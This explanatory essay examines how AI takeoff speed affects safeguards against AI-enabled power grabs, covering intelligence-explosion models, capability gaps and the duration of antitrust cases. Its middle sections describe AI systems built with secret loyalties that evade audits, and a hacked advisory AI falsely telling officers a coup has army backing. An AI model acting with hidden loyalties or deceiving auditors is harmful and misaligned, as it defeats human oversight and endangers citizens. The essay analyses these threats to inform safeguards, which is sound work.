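# How takeoff speed changes which safeguards against AI-enabled power grabs matter

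## Takeoff and AI-enabled power grabs

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from being able to do all AI research itself to being far more capable than any human. It ends in superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task. Researchers' estimates of how long takeoff would last range from months or less to many years.

The length of takeoff matters for politics as well as engineering. A person or small group that controls very capable AI might use it to gain power that others can no longer check, either in a sudden coup or by gradually weakening the limits on an office. This is called an AI-enabled power grab. Societies already have ways to stop people who reach for too much power, such as courts, elections, competition law, a free press, and soldiers who refuse illegal orders. Most of these work at the pace of human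 institutions, and takeoff may be faster.

### Measuring a takeoff

The classic definition of takeoff comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Takeoff begins when a machine matches a representative human adult who has access to the information sources and technology of a developed country. Later, the machine equals the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and takeoff ends when it vastly exceeds that. How soon takeoff begins is separate from how long it lasts, so someone can think human-level AI is a century away and still expect takeoff to take a week.

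Bostrom divided takeoffs into slow ones, which take decades or centuries, moderate ones, which take months or years, and fast ones, which take minutes, hours or days. The moderate category is too wide for a question about courts and legislatures, since it includes both six months and six years. It helps to split that category instead, so that a fast takeoff lasts about a year or less and a slow one lasts several years or more.

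The end points of takeoff are hard to define too, because people mean different things by "human-level" and "superintelligent". Some modellers instead define them by the jobs AI can do. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how compute growth affects agreements to restrain AI, defines takeoff as starting with a model that automates machine learning engineering and ending with one that surpasses human scientists in every domain.

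In 2023 Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on takeoff speeds that centres on a different period, the time between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that can do 100%. Scott Alexander summarises the report in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson's period depends on what AI is able to do, so it doesn't get longer because a bank is slow to adopt AI. It ends roughly where Bostrom's starts, because AI that can do every cognitive task as well as a human professional is human-level AI. Davidson treats the time from there to superintelligence separately. Two people who both expect "a three-year takeoff" may therefore mean periods that hardly overlap.

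In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra has since proposed measuring takeoff outside the AI companies, by the speed of progress in physical technology. The baseline is the average pace at which scientists and engineers have improved batteries, materials, robots, spacecraft and similar things over the last 20 years. The measure is how many years of progress at that pace each calendar year would bring if AI automated all the intellectual work in those fields. On this scale, one means no takeoff and 100 means a century of engineering progress every year.

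Cotra uses the measure to separate views that sound alike. On the fast view, AI that improves AI software becomes vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology barely changes. The new AI then produces in months, weeks or days what would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI speeds up its own development only once machines have also taken over the whole chain of physical production that AI depends on. That takes longer, and outsiders see signs of it earlier. Even on the slow view, the world becomes unrecognisable within years.

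Economic output is another measure of takeoff speed. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year, a pace that would still be extreme by historical standards. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that this definition and Bostrom's can classify the same takeoff differently if rapid gains happen inside laboratories before anyone deploys them. That case is awkward for assessing the risk of power grabs, because growth figures would look normal while a company already had AI far beyond anything on sale.

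Cotra's measure relates most directly to power. Cotra reasons that a country with a six-month lead in AI can probably impose its will on everyone else if that lead produces weapons technology centuries ahead of theirs, but not if it produces only slightly better batteries.

### Why "continuous" does not mean "slow"

Takeoff could be fast even though AI has improved fairly smoothly so far, with each model somewhat better than the last. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, distinguishes the speed of takeoff from its continuity. Speed is how quickly AI becomes superintelligent, while continuity is closer to a measure of how surprising each step is, given past trends. Alexander compares fast but continuous progress to Mount Everest, which is steep even though any point on its face is only a little higher or lower than the points a millimetre away.

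The post *Continuous doesn't mean slow* (2023), evidently Davidson's work, gives a reason to expect this combination. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just trained one owns enough chips to run a great many copies. Training GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, took an estimated 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ a second over an assumed four months. Producing one token (a word or a piece of one) takes about 10¹² calculations, so the same chips could produce three million tokens a second. At ten tokens a second per task, they could run 300,000 tasks at once.

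The number of tasks an AI company can run in parallel grows with each generation of model. Suppose the next model has ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and its developers train it on ten times as much data. Training then takes a hundred times as much computing power, but running the model takes only ten times as much, so the company can handle ten times as many tasks at once. Two generations after GPT-4, it could handle about 30 million. If that model were as good at AI research as the company's average researcher, the company would go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions.

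In this story, the workforce jumps in size when an ordinary improvement, in line with the trend, carries a model past the level of a human researcher. How much faster research would then go is harder to estimate, because multiplying the staff by a hundred thousand would not multiply discoveries by the same amount. The post's answer is "much faster", with the caveats that this is hard to know and that companies could choose not to use AI this way.

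Continuous progress makes it somewhat easier to respond in time. Christiano expects warning signs because AI will speed up AI research slightly, then modestly, before it does so dramatically. But if these steps pass quickly, they leave little time to respond, and only people who can observe them will be warned.

### Why seizing power has always taken many people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the most detailed treatment of how AI could help a small group take over a state. Forethought is a research institute that studies AI strategy. The paper's argument starts from the fact that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, who can stall, leak information or refuse to cooperate.

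In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains how military coups work. Officers use troops to take control abruptly. He draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a coup succeeds when everyone in the armed forces comes to expect that it will. Soldiers do not want to fight their own side, so they join whoever seems likely to win. Plotters therefore capture radio stations and announce victory before they have won. Another common trick is to call the senior commanders together, announce that they all support the coup, and wait for nobody to object. A minority of the army can win this way if the rest do not realize that they are the majority.

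An executive coup is slower. A lawful head of state fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law to concentrate power, until no check remains. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century and, in most observers' judgement, an authoritarian state by 2020, though it is hard to say on which day the coup took place.

Both kinds of power grab depend on cooperation, which people can withdraw afterwards. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that met such widespread discontent that it eventually handed power back to a more democratic regime. The soldiers could hold the buildings, but they needed other people to keep the country running. With sufficiently capable AI, a ruler could replace people who refuse to cooperate, including civil servants who might resign and factory workers who might strike.

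Forethought accepts that no country will automate its whole army or bureaucracy overnight, but does not think a plotter needs the whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. Davidson said in the interview that 10% of a country's military AI would be enough if it answered to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing whenever the legal situation was unclear.

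### Three risk factors

Forethought identifies three ways in which AI would raise the risk of a coup if it surpassed top human experts in the skills that matter for taking power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

**AI loyal to one leader.** Here, an AI system is loyal to a person if its developers built it to put that person's orders first. This loyalty can be open. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military under pressure from a rival power buys robots to replace its soldiers. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority. The robots will therefore sometimes carry out illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused.

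According to the paper, this probably would not happen by default, since armies and governments would face pressure to make their AI follow the law. The danger it describes is that the correct behaviour is hard to write down. A head of state has real authority over the armed forces, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about what the law is. A leader who wants obedient AI can exploit that uncertainty, most easily in wartime.

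**Secret loyalties.** AI can also appear to serve an institution while working for someone else, as a human spy does. In Forethought's fictional example, Dr Reeves runs a centralised American AI project. Reeves replaces the human researchers with AI that answers only to him or her, then orders it to build a hidden loyalty into every later system. The armed forces eventually deploy these systems after rigorous security testing finds nothing, and Reeves's robots surround the White House.

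The evidence for this risk is thinner. By 2025 researchers had trained models that conceal their aims until they can act on them, but the deception was basic and easy to discover, and producing it took a lot of technical work. Detection methods will also improve. Forethought argues that an auditor may still fail because its own AI is weaker than the developer's, or because the developer has not given the auditor enough access to the model and its training data.

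**Exclusive access to the strongest capabilities.** People with equally good AI could use it to keep each other in check, so the danger arises when a few have much better AI than the rest. In one scenario, most of a country's military personnel take strategic advice from the same AI system, but only a handful of officers are cleared to use the most advanced hacking tools. Those officers hack the advice system and make it tell everyone at once that their coup already has the army's support. The message serves the same purpose as the broadcast from Singh's radio station, but each person hears it from an adviser they trust.

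Access to the most capable AI can narrow in two ways. The leading project, meaning the company or government programme with the most capable AI, may pull away from its rivals. Within that project, a few executives or officials may keep the best models for themselves, particularly once AI has replaced the researchers who needed access to them. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. At ordinary rates of progress, this delay leaves the public only slightly behind, but during a fast takeoff it could leave them with far less capable models.

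Open and secret loyalties in AI systems can enable a coup only when governments or militaries deploy those systems. Exclusive access can enable one without such deployment, because a group with good enough AI could design and build its own weapons. These factors also reinforce one another. A chief executive whose AI workforce obeys without question can order it to install secret loyalties, and one with exclusive access to the best AI can hide those loyalties from auditors with weaker AI.

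The people most likely to attempt a power grab are those whose positions already give them a head start. Forethought names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Company leaders control how developers train the AI and who may use it, so the method that suits them best is building secret loyalties into the AI. A head of state can openly demand obedient systems and claim access to the strongest ones on national security grounds. Senior officers may hold clearances that even ministers lack, and they command the forces that would have to stand aside for a power grab to succeed.

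### Advance and reactive safeguards

Rapid change may favour people in a position to seize power even before they plan anything. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that regulators, legal systems and democratic procedures might lag behind a sudden acceleration in AI, and that political elites might temporarily gain much more actual power, which they could use to capture institutions. How much others can do about it depends on how much they prepared beforehand.

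Bostrom argued in 2014 that takeoff speed determines how people can respond. In a takeoff that lasts decades, they can try one approach after another, train experts, organise campaigns and negotiate treaties. Better solutions make most of their early preparations obsolete. In a takeoff that lasts hours or days, the outcome depends on "preparations previously put in place". At the slow end of that range, somebody might still have time to act, as a president can open the nuclear suitcase, but only if the action were very simple or planned and programmed in advance. In a takeoff of intermediate length, Bostrom thought, people could apply existing systems to the new problem but would have no time to develop new ones.

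The same contrast divides safeguards against power grabs into two groups. Advance safeguards are in place before takeoff and work without a new decision by a slow institution. They include limits on use, which are rules about what the leading project may do with its AI and for whom. For instance, Forethought proposes that developers train AI systems to refuse to help insert secret loyalties. Another advance safeguard is multi-party access control, under which no single person can use or alter the most capable AI without the agreement or knowledge of others.

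A reactive safeguard starts working only after someone notices a problem and an institution decides to act. Under antitrust law, a competition authority has to conclude that a company has become too dominant, bring a case and win it before the company must break itself up. New legislation is also reactive when it responds to an existing danger, because legislators have to learn of the danger, agree on a text and pass it.

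Both laws and technical measures can be either advance or reactive safeguards. Suppose that, years before takeoff, a parliament passes a statute requiring developers to record every use of their strongest models. Although the statute was slow to pass, it is an advance safeguard once the recording runs automatically. An automatic alarm inside an AI company, however, is reactive if nothing happens until the board has met and voted.

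## How speed changes the time available to stop a power grab

Takeoff speed affects how far the leading project can pull ahead of the people who might restrain it, and how long they have to act. Both effects come from a feedback loop in which AI does the research that produces better AI.

### The feedback loop

Economists often model technological progress as a balance between growing research effort and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply a model of this kind to AI software:

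dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the level of AI software, which rises when developers find ways to get more or better work out of the same chips. E is research effort, in numbers of human researchers or their AI equivalents. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

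The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much additional research effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is below 1, the gain is smaller because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an easy gain that developers have already used up.

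While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, E depends on A. If better software halves the computing power that each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them. If it instead makes each AI researcher more capable, Chan and colleagues assume that research effort rises in proportion, which they call potentially questionable. In both cases E = kA, where k is a constant, and the growth rate becomes k^λ × A^(λ−β).

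That growth rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β. Researchers therefore use the ratio r = λ/β. When r is above 1, each improvement speeds up the next. When r is 1, the growth rate stays constant, and when r is below 1, growth slows. Researchers can try to measure r, which is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses a toy example to show how progress could fizzle out or accelerate. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. But if the second doubling takes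 only three papers and the third takes 4.5, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, so progress accelerates.

The value of r is about 0.6 in the fizzle and 1.7 in the accelerating case. The accelerating case is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing more chips. Taken literally, the toy example reaches infinity after eight months. Chan and colleagues note that in reality r must eventually fall below 1, because progress will hit computational and physical limits. Nobody knows how far away those limits are.

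Software progress can be fast even if it eventually fizzles. Forethought considers a case in which r is 0.7 and software takes a month to double when AI first automates all AI research. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about thirtyfold in just under a year. This depends on the starting speed, which could be high. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough chips to run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's models.

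### What limited computing power does to the loop

In the equation, chips matter only for running AI researchers, but developers also need them to run experiments and train new models. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold while the supply of chips stays the same, they may spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) considers a case in which research output depends on both researchers and computing power for experiments, with computing power accounting for about two-thirds of the combined effect. In that case, if the number of AI researchers grows but the computing power for experiments does not, the effective value of r falls to a third of what it would otherwise be. An r of 1.5 would become 0.5, and software progress would slow down instead of accelerating. If research needs both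 inputs in fixed proportion, the feedback loop fails whatever the value of r.

The available data support opposite answers about how well researchers can make up for missing experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, first estimate that computing power and research labour are strong substitutes, which would let the loop continue. When they account for the growing size of frontier experiments, they find that the two are strong complements, so extra researchers achieve little without extra chips. The answer depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in the largest models. Chan and colleagues point out that developers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but nobody knows how far they will be able to extrapolate.

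Another problem, Tadepalli argues, is that a single number for software doesn't distinguish more AI researchers from better ones. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than a leading expert. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, or how much work AI does per unit of computing power, from capability, or the share of research tasks it can do. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, research gets stuck on the tasks that only people can do. Developers who improve only capability have to spread the same chips over more and more tasks.

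The model also has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Ho and Whitfill note that economists designed it for economies whose inputs grow by a few percent a year, and that with a large enough AI workforce it would predict almost instant progress. Real researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The model is therefore better at showing which forces matter than at predicting a date. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

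### How a three-month lead becomes a large gap

A lead is how far the leading project is ahead of the next one in calendar time. What it is worth depends on how much AI improves during that time:

gap in capability = (growth factor per year)^(lead in years)

Suppose the capability that developers get from each unit of computing power grows tenfold a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates a similar recent pace, with gains of about threefold a year from better training algorithms and another threefold from improvements made after training. At tenfold a year, a developer with a three-month lead would get about 1.8 times (10^0.25) as much capability from each unit of computing power as its rival. The rival could make up the difference by using 1.8 times as many chips.

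If progress is ten times faster, capability grows tenfold every five weeks or so. The same three-month lead then puts the leader ahead by a factor of 10^2.5, or about 316, and no rival could close that gap by buying chips. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress could reach ten times today's pace about a year and a half after full automation, if r stayed near their central estimates and no other bottleneck appeared.

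The gap between the leader and a rival also widens while progress is still accelerating. In Forethought's toy explosion, suppose a rival starts the same process three months after the leader. When the leader reaches four AI researchers, after three and a half months, the rival has one. When the leader reaches 128, just before the end of the seventh month, the rival has four. In the fizzle, the rival is never more than one doubling behind.

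These calculations assume that the follower stays on the same path as the leader, exactly three months behind. Daniel Kokotajlo made a mistake about this and later corrected it. His *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) argued that one group could gain the ability to dominate the world even in a fairly gradual takeoff. The argument relied on leads of a few months to three years, which are common in technology, lasting through the takeoff.

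In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo explains the error by comparing the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If one starts three seconds ahead, it stays three seconds ahead while the distance between them grows. The same is true of projects that rely only on their own discoveries. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research that everyone can use, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the lead in time shrinks sharply. To stay three years ahead when everyone is innovating ten times faster, the leader needs ten times as many secret ideas.

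A three-month lead is therefore most likely to survive when one company's AI makes most of the important discoveries and the company keeps them to itself. A fast takeoff based on internal deployment (the use of AI inside the organisation that built it) fits this description well, unlike a slow takeoff in which many companies publish and sell their advances. Even then, Kokotajlo thought a company responsible for 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of an advantage.

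Other factors could widen or narrow the gap. Spies or departing employees could take the leader's ideas to a rival, and a rival with more chips could progress faster than the leader did. The leader could extend its lead by attracting the best researchers or lobbying for rules that hold competitors back. If progress slows near a physical limit, the follower reaches almost the same level three months later. A very large gap may therefore be temporary, but a group seeking power only needs it to last long enough to act.

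### Could a company overpower a state?

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, published in June 2026, Cotra (2026) observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. At today's pace of progress, a gap that small leaves their products fairly interchangeable. If AI starts to accelerate AI research enormously, there is a good chance that a company with the same lead would soon have AI vastly more powerful than its competitors'.

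Cotra thinks this would endanger governments because people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. Software developers already use AI to find and fix security flaws before attackers can exploit them, and auditors may need it to detect fraud that happens too fast for people to follow. This works as long as the defenders' AI is roughly as good as the attackers'. If one company's AI is far better than any other, only that company's own AI can guard against it.

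The company could then sell AI loyal to its chief executive to the police and the armed forces, or use its exclusive access to the best AI to develop weapons that threaten even the American military. Cotra suggests one remedy concerning access to internal models and another concerning AI that obeys the law. A reader named Linch replied that governments would more likely nationalise the companies, partly or fully, which might give this power to the executive branch instead.

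One objection to the weapons route is that armies and factories take much longer to build than software. MacAskill and Moorhouse model research effort, for technology in general, as depending on both cognitive and physical inputs. If cognitive work had a weight of 0.6, for example, a thousandfold increase in it would raise research effort only about 63-fold if laboratories and equipment stayed the same. They also allow that more AI research might take a few years to lead to new technology. Chan and colleagues add that even superhuman AI would have to wait for experiments and for suppliers of specialised materials. Cotra calls rapid weapons development plausible but does not estimate how long it would take, which makes it the least certain step in the argument.

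The objection is weaker against methods that need no new factories. Chan and colleagues mention targeted persuasion of key decision-makers and cyberattacks. Kokotajlo likewise imagined a corporation using advanced technology to take over the American government through lobbying and activism rather than war. And a plotter who controls AI systems that a military has already deployed does not have to build an army.

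Physical delays can also hurt the defenders. Chan and colleagues point out that a virus spreads by itself once released, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person. If AI sped up the design of both, the attacker would still gain more time than the defender.

### The timing test

Whether a safeguard can stop a power grab in time depends on two durations. Its response time is the time it needs to notice a problem, decide what to do and make the decision bind. The window is the time between the first visible reason to act and the point after which nobody can stop the person or group concerned. The safeguard works in time only if:

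time to notice + time to decide + time to enforce < window

A fast takeoff shortens the time available to stop a power grab but does little to shorten the time people need to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining that the technological and political changes of 1925 to 2025 had all happened in ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that the participants would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

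If everything sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner. But people cannot think, learn or talk to one another ten times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the effect would be like keeping technology at its usual pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

Legally required waiting periods can delay decisions even in an emergency. In late 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held a key meeting on emergency approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this may have been because the FDA has to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. AI could help officials gather evidence and draft decisions, but they would still have to wait out the notice period unless somebody changed the rule.

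Secrecy also leaves less time to stop a power grab, because outsiders can't respond until they notice something. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without outsiders being able to see it. Enforcement may also become harder while a court or regulator is reaching a decision, as the company's AI improves.

### The same power grab at two speeds

In a hypothetical takeoff, the chief executive of an invented company called Tarn stops selling its best model and reserves it for ten trusted colleagues, who use it to gain influence over government ministries and the armed forces. When 40% of the takeoff period has passed, a journalist reveals that Tarn's internal AI is far better than anything it sells. By the time 80% has passed, the state depends so heavily on Tarn's systems that it can no longer enforce an order against the company.

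Suppose the government needs three months to establish the facts, 15 months to agree on a response and six months to enforce it, making two years in total.

| | One-year takeoff | Ten-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Journalist's report | Month 5 | Year 4 |
| Enforcement becomes impossible | Month 10 | Year 8 |
| Window | About 5 months | 4 years |
| Government's response time | 2 years | 2 years |
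| Outcome | About 19 months too late | 2 years to spare |

In the one-year takeoff, halving the government's response time would not be enough. Even if the government decided what to do on the day of the report, it would still need six months to enforce the decision. The whole process would have to take less than about five months to work.

The example may overstate how much time the government would have in the fast case, because it places the journalist's report at the same relative point in both takeoffs. Accelerating progress can look modest for a long time. In Forethought's toy model of an intelligence explosion, the AI workforce doubles only twice in the first four months and then five more times in the next three. If the journalist notices the gap only after it has become large, the government could have only weeks to act.

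If Tarn had to spend two more years building factories and weapons before it could seize power, the window in the one-year takeoff would grow to about 29 months. The government would then act with almost five months to spare, provided it could still enforce its decisions during construction. The speed of physical production therefore matters a great deal for slow safeguards, but only if the plotter needs new physical equipment.

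A ten-year takeoff doesn't guarantee that a safeguard will succeed, either. Tarn's leaders would have four years after the report to lobby legislators, challenge the government in court or make themselves indispensable. The timing test shows whether a safeguard has enough time to work, but a safeguard that has enough time can still fail for other reasons.

### How fast AI is improving now

These response times can be judged against recent AI progress. The evaluation organisation METR measures how long skilled people take to do the tasks that AI can complete. Tadepalli cites a doubling time of four to seven months for this measure, while Chan and colleagues put it at about three months since 2024. If the length doubled every seven months, AI that could do a one-hour task when Tarn's government started work would be able to do an 11-hour task two years later. If it doubled every three months,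 the AI would be able to do a 256-hour task, or more than six weeks of full-time work.

Progress in automating AI research is more directly relevant to takeoff. According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August.

Scores on fixed tests have also risen quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025 and its GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026.

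These percentages give a sense of how much can change while an institution deliberates. If a government as slow as the one in the example had started investigating in May 2025, it would have reached its decision in November 2026 and could not have enforced it for another six months. The percentages cannot go into the equation for A, because a test score cannot exceed 100% however good the AI becomes.

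## How long antitrust takes

Antitrust law (competition law in Europe) is the traditional legal answer to a company that has become too powerful. Governments have used it against several large technology companies. In two big cases against Google, one American and one European, the company's deadline for changing its behaviour came nearly seven years after the investigation began.

### The steps of a monopoly case

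An American monopoly case starts with an investigation by the Department of Justice or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). If the agency files a complaint, the two sides spend months or years exchanging documents and questioning witnesses before a trial. The judge then decides whether the company broke the law (liability). If it did, the two sides argue about the remedy, and either can appeal. The European Commission investigates, brings charges and decides the case itself, and the company can then challenge the decision in two courts.

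**Microsoft.** The Department of Justice and a group of states sued Microsoft in May 1998, accusing it of illegally protecting its Windows monopoly against Netscape's web browser. The trial judge put the case on a fast track. According to the D.C. Circuit's appeal ruling, *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), the judge limited each side to 12 main witnesses and took their direct testimony in writing. The trial began five months after the complaint. The judge found Microsoft liable in April 2000 and ordered the company broken up in June, about two years after the suit began.

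This haste later caused delay. The judge had held only one hearing on the remedy and refused to take more evidence. In June 2001 the appeals court threw out the break-up order, partly for that reason and partly because the judge had given secret interviews to reporters. The Department of Justice then settled for restrictions on Microsoft's conduct. The final judgment came in November 2002 and the last appeal ruling in June 2004, according to the department's *United States v. Microsoft Corporation* case file.

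The D.C. Circuit thought the Microsoft case had moved quickly for its size, taking three years from complaint to appeal ruling. It was more troubled that six years had passed since Microsoft's first disputed conduct, "an eternity in the computer industry". It explained that by the time a court can rule, innovation may have made an order about the old conduct pointless, and judges may not know how to restore competition in a market that has changed so much.

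**Google search.** The Department of Justice announced a review of large online platforms in July 2019 and sued Google in October 2020. It argued that Google had illegally shut out rivals by paying Apple and others to make Google the default search engine. The trial began in September 2023, nearly three years after the complaint (Department of Justice, 2025). The judge ruled on liability in August 2024 and on remedies in September 2025 (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). The judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but ordered it to share some search data with competitors. Settling the terms took another three months.

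In December 2020 the FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, for keeping a monopoly in social networking by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC lost in November 2025. The judge at the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) that the FTC had to prove that Meta currently had a monopoly, whether or not it had one in the past. By then Meta's apps mostly showed short videos and competed with TikTok and YouTube. A memo by the law firm Dechert, *FTC v. Meta Platforms* (2025), points out that the court's opinions in 2021 and 2022 had not mentioned TikTok.

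Delay weakened the FTC's case against Meta because TikTok grew in the meantime and eroded Meta's position. In a case against an AI company, delay could strengthen the evidence of a monopoly if the leading project were pulling away from its rivals, although the court's order would still come late.

The European Commission opened the Google Shopping case in November 2010, after competitors complained that Google placed its own price comparison service above theirs in search results. The Commission spent years negotiating over voluntary changes before it brought charges in April 2015. In June 2017 it fined Google €2.42 billion and gave the company 90 days to stop. Google lost its first appeal in 2021 and its last in September 2024, but had to comply with the order while it appealed.

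| | Microsoft | Google search | Meta | Google Shopping (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation opens | About 1996 | July 2019 | June 2019 | November 2010 |
| Complaint or charges | May 1998 | October 2020 | December 2020 | April 2015 |
| Trial begins | October 1998 | September 2023 | April 2025 | No trial |
| Ruling on liability | April 2000 | August 2024 | November 2025 (Meta won) | June 2017 |
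| Final remedy | November 2002 | December 2025 | None | June 2017 |
| Last appeal ruling | June 2004 | Pending | Pending | September 2024 |
| Complaint to liability ruling | 1.9 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years | 2.2 years |
| Complaint to final remedy | 4.5 years | 5.1 years | None | 2.2 years |
| Complaint to last appeal ruling | 6.1 years | Over 6 years so far | Nearly 6 years so far | 9.4 years |

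Both American cases from 2020 are still on appeal. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government and the states appealed in February, asking for a ban on Google's payments for default placement. The court had not scheduled oral argument when the Department of Justice filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) on 21 October. The two sides had asked for a date as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The FTC announced its appeal in the Meta case on 20 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026). In October, it was still asking the appeals court to revive the suit.

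Even a binding order can take time to have an effect. Google had until mid-2026 to put most of the search remedies in place. In May the judge refused to pause the data-sharing requirement but said Google could ask again once a competitor was ready to receive the data, according to the docket in Law360's *United States of America et al v. Google LLC*. In late October Google was still disputing the terms the government wanted.

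### Antitrust and the timing test

The fictional government that tried to stop Tarn needed two years to respond, and the real cases took much longer. In the one-year takeoff, that government had about five months to act, which is how long the Microsoft case took to go from the complaint to the first day of trial.

Antitrust also fails in the ten-year version of the example, where the window runs from year 4 to year 8. An investigation that began on the day of the journalist's report and lasted as long as the Google search case would not change Tarn's behaviour until about year 11. A case as long as the Microsoft case would miss the deadline by six months even if the government filed its complaint on the day of the report.

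AI advanced a great deal while these cases were in court. When the government sued Google and Meta in late 2020, OpenAI's most advanced model was GPT-3, and ChatGPT would not be released for another two years. The remedy ruling in the Google case came 58 months after the complaint. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, the slowest of the recent estimates, it grows more than 300-fold in that time.

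### Faster tools

**Merger review.** Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the government and then usually wait 30 days. If officials ask for more information, the companies must generally wait another 30 days after providing it. The European Commission has 25 working days for a first review and 90 more for an in-depth one, with limited extensions. Delay hurts the merging companies because they cannot complete the deal until the waiting period ends, whereas a company in a monopoly case can usually carry on as before while the case proceeds.

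Merger cases are also easier to win. *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (Rancour, Schwartz and colleagues, 2025) explains that the agencies can typically presume harm if two merging competitors have a combined market share of 30%, which is less than a monopoly case usually requires. But officials still have to recognise the danger at the time. The FTC reviewed Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp and let both go ahead.

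Merger review is also limited to mergers, and AI developers and cloud companies have mostly formed partnerships instead. The British competition authority began asking about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023 and took 15 months to decide that it had no power to review the partnership as a merger. A project can also get ahead through its own research, without buying other companies. Merger review could still stop it from buying its closest rivals, which would matter most in a slow takeoff, when those rivals might still catch up.

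A preliminary injunction orders a company to stop a practice while the case continues. In December 1997, less than two months after the Department of Justice went to court, a judge barred Microsoft from forcing computer makers to include Internet Explorer with Windows 95. An appeals court overturned the injunction about six months later, ruling 2–1 that the lower court had made procedural and substantive errors, according to CNNfn's *Microsoft, DOJ timeline* (1999). An injunction can therefore come quickly enough for a fast takeoff, but a company may be able to get it overturned within months.

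**Interim measures.** The European Commission can issue a similar order itself if a company appears to be breaking the law and competition is at urgent risk of serious and irreparable damage. In October 2019 it used this power for the first time in 18 years, against the chipmaker Broadcom, less than four months after opening formal proceedings. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that would have kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp, about a month after extending its investigation to those terms.

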